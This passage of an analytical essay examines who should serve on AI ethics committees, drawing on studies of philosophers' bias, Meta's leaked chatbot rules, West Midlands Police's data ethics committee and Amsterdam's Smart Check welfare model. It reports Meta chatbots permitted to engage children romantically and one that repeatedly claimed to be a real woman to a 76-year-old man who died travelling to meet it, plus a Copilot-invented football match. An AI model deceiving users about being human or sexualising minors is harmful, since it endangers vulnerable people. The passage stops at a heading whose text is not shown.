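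Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, replies that the argument from common-sense morality fails. The argument certainly has a gap. Everyone can count, and arithmetic has to agree with what people find when they count, but that doesn't make everyone equally good at mathematics. Similarly, ordinary people may supply the starting points of moral theory and still be worse than philosophers at working out what follows.

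The comparison with mathematics fails when people disagree about their starting assumptions, which is often what divides a committee. A mathematician can usually show a doubter where the mistake is. But a philosopher who thinks detention based on a risk score is always wrong and a police officer who thinks it is sometimes necessary may agree about every fact and every step of the argument, and still reach different conclusions.

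A committee can get most of the benefit without settling the dispute. If a philosopher points out that a threshold of 28% implies a ratio of 2.6, the other members can check this themselves. But they would have to defer if the philosopher simply told them that 2.6 was the right ratio. Archard's worry about democracy is serious in that case, because the committee would be imposing one profession's answer on people who had no say in it. It seems reasonable to give philosophers a seat and an equal vote, and to expect them to influence the other members through arguments those members can follow.

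### Do philosophers judge cases more reliably?

Singer's argument also leads to a testable prediction. If training in moral argument corrects for bias, irrelevant details should affect philosophers less than they affect other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

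Each participant read two versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about killing one person to save five. In one version, someone flips a switch to send a runaway boxcar onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, someone either pushes a person in front of the boxcar or drops a person there through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The researchers randomised the order of the two versions, which should not affect whether an act is right.

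The order made a substantial difference. Across all participants, flipping the switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. When the switch came first, 24% rated switching and pushing as equally bad or good, but when pushing came first, 45% did. The researchers found no evidence that philosophers were less affected, although their sample was large enough to detect even a fairly small advantage. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two acts the same rating when the switch came first, and 56% did when pushing came first. The difference between ethicists and other philosophers was not statistically significant, so ethicists may not be more susceptible, but the results give no reason to think they are immune.

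The second test described a disaster that would kill several hundred people. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of them and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when the same options were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

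Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to reflect, consider other ways of describing the case, and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long, but the order and wording of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers who already knew the puzzles, claimed expertise in them, or said they held stable opinions about them did no better. The two researchers say this surprised them. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed the order effects.

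The participants' choices might be defensible if they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because answers to the second scenario moved towards an even split even though the wording was the same.

The most worrying problem for a committee is that the applicant controls both the order and the wording of the material. The hospital's team could write that the infection alarm catches 40 of 50 infections, or that it misses ten. It could begin by describing a similar alarm at a famous hospital, or one that was a disaster. Having a philosopher on the committee apparently doesn't protect against this. A simple precaution would be to make applicants state every important result both ways, and to have members read the material in different orders and write down their views before they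 meet. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest changing how choices are presented to people, or training people with feedback, instead of relying on more reflection.

The experiments are much weaker evidence against including philosophers at all. Participants answered alone, typically within two minutes, with no colleagues to point out that they had just judged a similar case differently. The experiments also didn't test whether they could find a hidden premise in a developer's risk assessment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier work showing that philosophers did unusually well on problems with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students were better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. The comparison group did about as badly on the trolley and disaster cases, so replacing the philosopher with another academic wouldn't fix the bias.

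The order of cases also affected judgments about general principles less consistently than judgments about the cases themselves. In their 2012 study, order seemed to change whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the view that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. In the later study, 59% accepted it after seeing the cases in one order and 62% after the other, a difference that could easily be chance. This modestly supports having a committee agree on its criteria before it reads an application.

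### The Meta chatbot rules

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say (his articles appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

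The rules barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 in terms that suggested the child was sexually desirable, but allowed them to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of him was a masterpiece. Examples of acceptable role play with a minor included leading the minor to a bed. The rules also allowed chatbots to argue that black people are less intelligent than white people and to recommend healing crystals for advanced colon cancer. According to the document, the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers.

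Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the examples about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, but didn't change other passages that Reuters had flagged. The passages about children are unlikely to have been a slip, since someone had written sample dialogue and chosen an age at which stricter limits applied. But approval of a document this long doesn't prove that every approver read every example.

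Horwitz also found that reviewers had set no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or inviting users to meet them. Reviewers don't need to understand how a language model works to ask whether it should tell a confused person that it is human. In March 2025, a Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie repeatedly assured Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose mind had been failing since a stroke, that it was a real woman, and gave him a New York address. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and died of his injuries.

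Later in 2025, Meta limited teenagers to chatbots for education and creativity, and a spokesperson admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder (2025). In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, but they could still use its main assistant, according to Digital Watch's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*.

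That month, a court also released some of Meta's internal messages, which New Mexico's attorney general had obtained in a lawsuit over harm to children. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, describes them. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors was neither "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Another employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls, but that managers of the AI product refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

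Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking. The filing contains no messages that Zuckerberg wrote himself, and Stone points out that, according to the same documents, Zuckerberg did not want younger users to have sexually explicit chatbots or adults to create underage romantic chatbots. In August 2026, Meta settled separate lawsuits over alleged harm to children on its platforms, agreeing with 52 attorneys general to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its apps for teenagers. It admitted no wrongdoing, Tech Policy Press reported.

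### Ethicists, or employees?

This seems to reflect very badly on ethicists. The rules about children raised a moral question that most parents could answer immediately, and the document records an ethicist's approval. Any company that cites having an ethicist as evidence that its product is acceptable should have to explain why that didn't work at Meta.

But lawyers, policy staff and engineers also approved the rules, so the case gives no reason to think that ethicists are worse than the people who would replace them. The approvers all worked for Meta and, like the members of any internal board, had careers to protect. Current and former employees told Horwitz that Meta's policies reflected its wish to get people to use the chatbots more, and two of them said that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for being too cautious and making the chatbots boring.

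The court documents complicate this explanation, because Sinha and Davis also worked for Meta, yet they evidently saw a problem and objected in writing. Their jobs were about child safety, which may have made the danger more obvious to them than to someone reviewing hundreds of pages on many subjects. It is also unclear whether they objected to the passages that Reuters published. On the state's account, executives overruled employees who had judged the chatbots correctly. If so, they would have overruled a better philosopher too.

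The case is stronger evidence against approval by a company's own staff than against ethicists, but it is only one case. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the chief ethicist objected and was overruled, overlooked the passages, or thought they were acceptable. Only the last would clearly be a failure of ethical judgment. Written opinions from each reviewer would make it possible to tell which happened. An outside monitor could also help. According to Fortune (2026), New Mexico wants the court to appoint one for child safety, paid for by Meta, who could investigate the company's internal systems, hear from employees in confidence and report to the public.

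## What does a committee miss without technical knowledge?

Meta's chatbot rules were in plain English, so anyone who read them closely could have objected. Test results are harder to judge without technical knowledge. A lawyer can understand every sentence of a developer's report and still not notice that the main figure is the wrong one to look at.

Research ethics committees already have this problem. According to WHO, gaps in expertise on AI are common to them worldwide. Members may not know the methods well enough to judge a project's risks or suggest ways of reducing them, and they may have neither training nor the money to consult outside experts. Committees at universities that invest heavily in AI are probably better off than government committees that rarely see it. Many members are volunteers, so even those with the right knowledge may be short of time, and a review can turn into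 ticking boxes. (WHO also worries that committees review research before some of its risks have appeared, which no amount of expertise would fix.)

Committees also depend on what researchers disclose, such as a model's error rate or training data. A member who doesn't know there are several kinds of error rate won't notice if the researchers report only the most flattering one.

WHO describes a committee that reviewed a plan to detect depression from teenagers' voices. The researchers wanted to record 25 patients aged 13 to 18 who were already in treatment for depression and related disorders, and a company would search the recordings for patterns. The committee asked who would own the resulting tool, what would happen to the recordings, who could listen to them, and what the company could do with the results. These are good questions, but a lawyer with no technical knowledge could have asked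 most of them. WHO lists others the committee could have asked, including what evidence supported the idea and whether 25 patients were enough.

A statistician would probably have started with the sample size of 25. If the program recognised depression in 20 of these patients, its sensitivity would be 80%, but with so few patients the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 93%. Worse, everyone in the study was a psychiatric patient, so a program that called every teenager ill would have scored 25 out of 25. The researchers could not have measured specificity unless they had recordings of healthy teenagers from somewhere else.

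The committee was right to care about privacy, but asking ill teenagers to take part in a study that can't answer its research question is also an ethical problem. WHO cites international guidelines under which unsound research on people is unethical for this reason.

A committee member who has never tested a language model is unlikely to think of two problems that WHO raises. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may be repeating memorized answers rather than working them out. Its answers may also change when someone words a question slightly differently.

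### The West Midlands committee

The best-documented committee of this kind advises West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area in England. In 2018 the force set up a Data Analytics Lab, which builds programs that predict, for example, who will commit serious crimes. In 2019 the Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, set up a data ethics committee to review the lab's work.

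The committee includes lawyers, computer scientists, ethicists, lay members and people from the police. It meets every three months, publishes most of its papers, and can recommend anything from approval to rejection. Its advice doesn't bind the chief constable, who makes the final decision.

For *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues interviewed ten members of the committee, six people from the lab and the police, and ten representatives of community groups, read the minutes, and looked at two of the lab's tools. Marion Oswald, the lead author, has chaired the committee since it began, and Claire Paterson-Young is a member. They left the analysis of the interviews with members and police to colleagues who had no direct link to the committee. Even so, some interviewees must have known that the chair was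 leading the project, which may have made them kinder, so the study's criticisms are more convincing than its praise.

### What the committee caught

The National Data Analytics Solution, a project to develop analytical tools for British police forces, built a model called Most Serious Violence. One interviewee from the lab or the police recalled offering the committee a "fifty four percent prediction" that a named person would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. The committee kept replying that 54% wasn't good enough. The developers later found an error in the code, and the real figure was much lower. They shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

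In *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*, Oswald (2022) reports that the committee opposed the model mainly because its precision was 38% at best, and also because there were too few safeguards against coercive use. The 54% figure comes from one person's memory and could refer to an earlier version or a different measure.

The committee was right to object to a figure it judged too low, and it helped to stop a bad model. But nothing in the study suggests that it found the coding error behind the figure. If the same error had produced a figure of 85%, members might well have accepted it.

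Whether 54% is too low also depends on what it measures. If 54 of every 100 people the model flagged would have committed an armed offence, that would be a very good forecast of a rare event, and might justify offering those people help, though not arresting them. If instead 54% of all the model's predictions were right, the model was barely better than tossing a coin. A member has to know enough to ask which was measured.

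The committee's other clear success concerned a tool for managing known offenders. One part of the tool gives each offender a harm score, based mainly on how recent, frequent and serious their crimes are. The other part is a model that predicts whether the offender will commit a high-harm crime in the next two years. Its inputs included records of stop and search, in which an officer stops someone and searches them for an unlawful item such as a weapon.

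Committee members worried about records of police searches that had found nothing, which show only that an officer suspected someone. Police search some groups much more often than others, so the model could learn to treat people as dangerous because officers had wrongly suspected them. The lab removed these records, and a police interviewee said this didn't make the model less accurate.

Seeing this problem took no technical skill, but checking for similar ones does. The committee also asked whether the remaining inputs could reveal a person's ethnicity indirectly. The lab tried to predict ethnicity from them and failed, and an interviewee took this as proof that nobody could do it. But the result shows only that one statistical method failed, and a more flexible one might have succeeded. A statistician on the committee would know to ask which methods the lab had tried.

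The committee also influenced projects that it never saw. One lab interviewee recalled warning colleagues that the lab wasn't prepared to defend certain proposals to the committee. Another interviewee complained that finished tools sat unused while people waited for permission from a body that had no power to give it. But one committee member thought the lab sometimes misunderstood the criticism and made changes that didn't address it.

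### A fall in precision

In November 2022 the committee received two evaluations of the model that predicts high-harm crime, one by the lab and one from outside. The lab's evaluation gave these results for September 2021 to April 2022:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% |
| Sensitivity | 75% |
| Specificity | 93% |
| Precision | 38% |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions, positive and negative, that are right. Precision had fallen since the first tests, while the other three measures had hardly changed. Oswald and colleagues checked the minutes of that meeting and every later one and found no comment on the fall.

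Three of these figures sound excellent and the fourth sounds terrible. The missing piece is the base rate, p, which anyone can work out from the other figures:

0.38 = (0.75 × p) / (0.75 × p + 0.07 × (1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the share of all offenders whom the model flags correctly. The bottom adds those it flags wrongly, which is 7% of everyone who doesn't go on to high-harm crime (100% minus the specificity of 93%). The solution is a base rate of about 5.4%. For 1,000 offenders, this gives:

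| | High-harm crime | No high-harm crime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 66 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 880 | 893 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

Out of 1,000 people, the model flags 107, 66 of them wrongly. Its accuracy is 92% because it classifies 921 people correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 946 correctly, so its accuracy would be higher, at almost 95%.

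In April 2019 the committee had praised the lab for trying not to label people wrongly as future serious offenders. This was the right moral aim, but the lab pursued it through high specificity, which couldn't show whether it had succeeded. Like the infection alarm, the model could have high specificity and still be wrong about most of the people it flagged. For four in five flags to be right at this base rate, with the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99%.

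The model may not have become worse at telling people apart, because precision also falls when the predicted event becomes rarer, as in the infection alarm example. The lab pointed out that only a few people moved on to high-harm crime in this period. The number of people classed as high harm had also jumped sharply in January 2022, for unexplained reasons. The model predicts two years ahead, but the evaluation covers eight months. If the evaluators counted only crimes from those months, some of the 66 may have committed one later.

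A statistician would want to know which explanation was right, because the lab should respond differently to each. If serious crime had become rarer, the lab could raise the score at which the model flags someone. If the evaluation had ended too early, the lab should wait and count again. If the jump came from a fault in the data, the lab should find it before anyone relies on the model.

The fall in precision may not have done much harm. Offender managers, the staff who supervise these people, rarely used the predictions, and a rebuilt version had much better precision in early tests. The minutes aren't a full record, so someone may have raised the fall at a meeting. But if everyone did miss it, a lack of experts doesn't fully explain why, since Oswald lists data science among the members' fields earlier that year. Presenting the results differently might have helped more than adding experts.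 If the lab had been required to write "66 of every 107 flags were wrong" next to the figure from the first tests, any member could have asked what had happened.

Members sometimes asked the right question but got an answer they couldn't use. An early version of the model used police logs processed with latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that groups words that tend to occur together into "topics" and estimates how strongly each document relates to each topic. In April 2019 the committee asked the lab to explain how it had chosen the topics. At the next meeting the lab supplied a list of the model's inputs, including 13 topics with labels such as "topic1_max_value".

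Nobody can tell from a label like that whether topic 1 is about knives, family quarrels or a particular neighbourhood. If it is about a neighbourhood, it could partly stand in for ethnicity, which the committee was trying to avoid. Someone who knew the method would have asked for the most common words in each topic, which it produces anyway, and a lay member could then have spotted a street name in the lists. The lab apparently stopped using these inputs when it rebuilt the model.

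### What happens after a flag

The committee also lacked information about how the force would use a model, which no statistician could have supplied. In July 2021 members complained that they could hardly judge a model's ethics without it. As with the courts' risk scores, whether 66 wrong flags are acceptable depends on what happens to the people the model flags.

The lab's staff often couldn't tell the committee how officers would use a tool, because they build the tools but don't control what officers do with them. A police interviewee thought the committee should ask operational officers instead of data scientists. That is sensible, although it is odd for a lab to design a tool without knowing what it is for. Police staff also change jobs often, and one committee member complained that people leave just when they have learned what they are doing.

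Some officers didn't welcome these questions. One interviewee recalled a discussion of a model involving drones that turned into a debate about whether the police should use drones at all, which the interviewee considered a matter for the chief constable. The chief constable does make that decision, but a committee can't give useful advice about the harm a model might cause if it can discuss only how well the model works and not what officers will do with it.

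The committee had no reliable way to find out later, either. Projects sometimes came back to it after launch, but no rule required this. One member thought there was a "tiny chance" that some projects were going ahead without anyone telling the committee.

Projects do return to the committee while the lab is still working on them. Three of the four data projects in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2024), the minutes of a meeting that June, had already been before the committee. One was the harm score for known offenders. The lab now wanted the score to include crimes that the police suspected someone of but hadn't charged them with. It presented case studies in which the extra data raised a person's score and might have prompted officers to step in earlier.

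A member asked how often this would have made a significant difference. The presenter said it was difficult to say because checking each case took so much work. Other members objected that the tool could now include someone who had never been charged with any crime, despite the presumption of innocence. Two of them, including Paterson-Young, said they could not approve it. Another member argued that preventing harm was itself an ethical aim. The committee asked for more information and for a check to prevent officers from selecting anyone on suspicion alone.

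Both sides had a serious moral case, but they lacked the most useful fact, which was how many people would get a higher score because of the extra data and never hurt anyone. A few cases in which the data would have helped don't show that. The lab could have taken 200 people at random from its older records, scored them with and without the extra data, and checked what they went on to do. According to Oswald and colleagues, the lab proposed the change partly to deal with the low precision, yet precision doesn't come up in the minutes of this discussion.

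### The invented football match

In its annual report for 2024/25, the committee, by then renamed the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, says its members' concerns led the force to change a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls. The force made the chatbot tell callers that they weren't talking to a real person, and let them bypass it to reach one. The panel also worried about the number of errors in a model that uses past stalking cases to predict who will commit or suffer serious crime, and asked the lab to bring it back after more work. The panel is describing its own achievements, but these are specific changes, and members didn't need to know how a language model works to ask for them.

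Microsoft Copilot, an ordinary office assistant, caused the force more trouble than any other AI tool. In November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham. On 16 October a safety advisory group for public events followed the police's recommendation and told Aston Villa to give the visiting fans no tickets. After strong public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing so that the group could reconsider. The police report of 24 October mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

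*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, traces the mistake to Copilot. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told both the inspectors and MPs that the force didn't use AI to prepare the report, but someone else at the force told the inspectors that the match came from a Copilot search and was "an AI hallucination". Guildford later admitted that Copilot was the source, apologised, said he had honestly believed the match came from a Google search, and announced his retirement.

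The match that Copilot invented appeared in a report written eight days after the group first advised banning the fans. It was evidence for the group's second discussion, not the first, so it would be wrong to say that Copilot caused the ban. Cooke does think the report's errors would already have been in the minds of the commanders who recommended it. He lists seven other errors in the report and doesn't attribute any of them to AI. For example, the police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam, when the Dutch police knew of only one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi fan. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias affected the force's case. An officer who already believes the fans are dangerous is less likely to check a search result that seems to fit.

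The ethics panel had apparently asked about Copilot a few weeks earlier. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, quotes minutes of a meeting on 17 September 2025 at which someone asked how the force would handle access to it and whether officers would be trained. Matt Welsted, an assistant chief constable, replied that the force already had a policy on access and permitted uses. He said the force was working out what training people needed, but training every officer would probably be very expensive. The tool would go to office-based support staff rather than frontline officers.

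The panel asked a good question about the right tool at the right time, but this didn't prevent the mistake. The reply was mostly about who would have Copilot, while the danger lay in what they would do with its answers. A better follow-up would have been to ask what staff must check before they copy an answer into a report. The JC doesn't quote anyone asking this, though someone may have. Anyone who had used such an assistant for a week could have thought of the question, so the problem wasn't a lack of engineering knowledge.

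The committee had already given the force advice that would have helped. Oswald reports that it wanted officers to treat the results of data analysis as intelligence and grade their reliability under the standard police system. Members had predictive models in mind, but the same rule would work for a chatbot's answer. Cooke found that some of the material in the October report hadn't gone through the force's intelligence unit, so nobody had checked all of it properly, although an officer could have disproved the match in a minute by looking at West Ham's fixtures.

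### Technical members, outside advisers or training?

In 2019 and 2020, the lab's scientists explained their methods to the West Midlands committee during meetings, but one member recalled that colleagues appreciated the effort and still didn't understand. The committee then recruited more statisticians, data scientists and economists, which worked much better. The same member now felt no need to understand some of the technical material, which leaves nobody to notice when the experts miss something.

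China's rules give a committee's AI experts a vote, while outside advisers can speak but not vote. A vote makes a technical member harder to ignore, but voting is a bad way to settle a technical question. If the developers tested a model on its own training data, and a statistician points this out, the test is invalid however the other members vote. It would be better for the committee to delay its vote until a technical member has written half a page on what the test results show and which of the developers' claims they don't support. The technical member should then have one vote like everyone else, because whether 66 wrong flags are too many isn't a technical question.

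Outside advisers let a committee match the expert to the project. No committee has enough seats for every field, and someone who can judge a voice recording may know nothing about hospital infections. But the members have to realise that they need help. The committee that reviewed the project on teenagers' voices doesn't seem to have asked whether 25 patients were enough, so it might not have thought to call a statistician. Someone on the committee also has to understand the adviser's report. The West Midlands committee had an outside evaluation to consider in November 2022, but its minutes don't mention the fall in precision.

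Training every member takes little time but can't do very much. Britain's Health Research Authority expects members of its research ethics committees to do five hours of training a year, though one West Midlands member could remember only a couple of sessions. Five hours is too short to teach a lawyer to find a mistake in a program, but it is enough to teach someone to fill in the table of 1,000 offenders, to ask what a percentage is a percentage of, and to compare a model with one that never flags anyone. A member who could do those three things would have had a good chance of noticing the problem with the offender model.

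A committee probably needs at least two technical members, so that one can disagree with the other. It probably also needs basic training for all members and some money for advisers on unusual projects. This judgement is based on one well-studied committee and a few examples. Nobody has compared similar committees with and without engineers to see which makes better decisions.

Even the best technical members need access to the code or the running program. An engineer who only reads documents can ask better questions than a philosopher but cannot check the answers. No member could have found the error in the violence model from a summary of its results, because someone had to check the code or run the program. Oswald points out that the West Midlands committee sees only what the force gives it and has no power to demand more. Oswald's own research team had the lab's cooperation but still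 couldn't look at one of the tools in use because it was confidential.

Engineers may also share the developers' blind spots. They learned the same methods and may accept the same data and measures of success without question. Someone who works on improving predictions may see a fruitless police search as just more useful data. Lab staff admitted that the committee raised questions they hadn't thought of, and one member complained that some colleagues got stuck in debates about theory or data science and forgot what the tool would do in the world.

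This is a good argument against an all-engineer committee, but a weak one against including any engineers. Engineers are more likely to share blind spots about what the data mean or whether the tool should exist than about arithmetic. In the West Midlands, the developers noticed some of the most important technical problems themselves. The lab reported the fall in precision and abandoned a model of tension between communities after failing to find a satisfactory link between reports of tension and violence.

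The choice of engineers also matters. Someone who has built similar tools for another police force will understand the model fastest, but is also the most likely to accept the developers' assumptions. A medical statistician would be a better choice for one of the seats. People who evaluate screening tests for rare diseases are used to finding that most positive results are wrong, and they have less reason to accept the police's interpretation of police records.

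## Should the people affected have seats?

The West Midlands committee has lay members, but the police haven't necessarily searched or scored them. There are two different arguments for giving seats to the people affected. One is that patients and welfare recipients, and the nurses and caseworkers who deal with them, know things that experts don't. The other is that people have a right to a say in what a powerful organisation does to them.

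Andrews (2022) argues in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* that ethics panels usually include nobody whom the system affects, so reviewers often lack the experience to see its full effects. A committee could test this claim by giving the same project description to welfare recipients and experts, asking each group to list what it expects to go wrong, and comparing the lists with what happens. If the recipients foresaw no problems that the experts had missed, this argument for giving them seats would fail.

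The argument from rights would still hold despite that result. Defendants may speak in court even if the judge could have predicted what they would say, and voters don't have to pass an exam. The right seems strongest against a government. As Andrews points out, people can choose whether to share their data with Google or Facebook, but they can't choose whether to deal with a state that can fine them, imprison them or take their children away.

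### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to flag welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later examined it together. Their main account, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), is unusually detailed because the city gave them the model and its documentation.

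Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and, over six years, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

An investigation is unpleasant even for an honest applicant. Officials can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home unannounced, and payments may arrive late. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Caseworkers chose whom to investigate, and the city hoped to use Smart Check to investigate fewer people while finding more of the errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

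Fraud investigators and data scientists built the model from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, to give each application a risk score, and it flagged those that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender and nationality, but other characteristics can partly stand in for these. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

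| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last looks worse for Dutch ones, the same conflict Chouldechova found in COMPAS. The city decided to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model treated non-Dutch applicants about 30% worse. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman.

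The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a program. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the team gave more weight in training to past cases in which a Western applicant had needed investigating or a non-Western applicant had not, and less weight to the reverse. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. However, Lighthouse found that full-time parents who had done nothing wrong had already been more likely than other people to be flagged, and that the correction widened this gap.

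### Approval and opposition

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff first presented Smart Check to it in autumn 2021.

After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the city should stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council argued that using characteristics such as year of birth to predict fraud was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data to find the roughly 3% of applications that were fraudulent was disproportionate. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control. The team removed age and some other variables and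 carried on, and the council stopped taking part.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, objected in 2023 that correcting the model for nationality would not make it fair to smaller groups within each nationality, such as migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes. He also thought it wrong in principle to judge people by predictions of unpredictable behaviour.

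The city's elected councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was supposed to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them.

The pilot later that year covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' first screening, and an enforcement officer checked its flags before any full investigation. This time, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, and according to Lighthouse it was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

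The city's account is more favorable, reporting that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is easier to believe because Lighthouse published the figures behind it, although the city had calculated them. Since the model had replaced the caseworkers, neither side could compare the two on the same applications.

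The gap between men and women may fairly be called "inconclusive." If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of everyone, a 22% difference would mean that about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike.

The project's staff wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project, and later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it. The city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. Groot Wassink said afterwards that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The councillors agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

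### Was the council right?

The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, predicted that Smart Check would treat groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics, select applications better, and cause fewer needless investigations. According to Lighthouse's figures, none of this happened. The three bodies that approved the project are harder to judge, because a data protection officer can correctly find that a program handles data lawfully and have no opinion on whether it will work.

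De Zwart correctly expected that closing one gap would leave or widen others; the gap for parents, for example, grew. But Lighthouse looked at one characteristic at a time, so nobody knows whether he was also right about migrant women in particular postcodes.

The Participation Council was right that the project would end badly, but only partly for the reasons it gave. Its objection to using age may well have been correct, but the city removed age, so the pilot couldn't test it. The council also distrusted the system more generally, and Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the possibility of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" it had opposed a pilot. The pilot did raise that concern, but the groups that fared worse were women and Dutch people, whereas most people would have worried about migrants because of the earlier scandals.

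The argument about the 3% is weaker than it looks, because the city was going to check every application anyway. Fraud is rare, so false alarms are a real worry, as with the police's offender model. But without Smart Check, caseworkers would still be looking for the same rare cases. The council needed to show that the program was more intrusive than the caseworkers or worse at identifying fraud.

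The council was right to complain about democratic control in March 2022, because the elected councillors didn't hear of the project for another year. The council wasn't predicting how the pilot would turn out, so its complaint would have been just as valid if the pilot had gone perfectly.

One failed project is not much evidence that welfare recipients are good at foresight. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, and a body that opposes every algorithm will be right about each one that fails. Its record on projects that succeeded would show whether it could tell good projects from bad ones. Still, it was sensible to distrust a Dutch welfare algorithm in 2021 given how earlier ones had turned out, and the professionals who approved Smart Check had access to the same news coverage.

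Recipients may have known more about the caseworkers than about the program. When reporters asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing system, she replied that the council had always said it was there. The city confirmed a bias only when it needed a benchmark for its model. Van der Vliet had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, and women were among those the caseworkers wrongly flagged more often.

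Front-line experience didn't prevent Smart Check's failure either. Fraud investigators worked on the project for years and knew how an investigation goes wrong, but they couldn't tell from this how the model would behave on new applications. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. If so, a caseworker or recipient on the committee will help more with questions about daily life, such as what a late payment does to a family, than with predicting which way a model will be biased.

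### What lay people foresee

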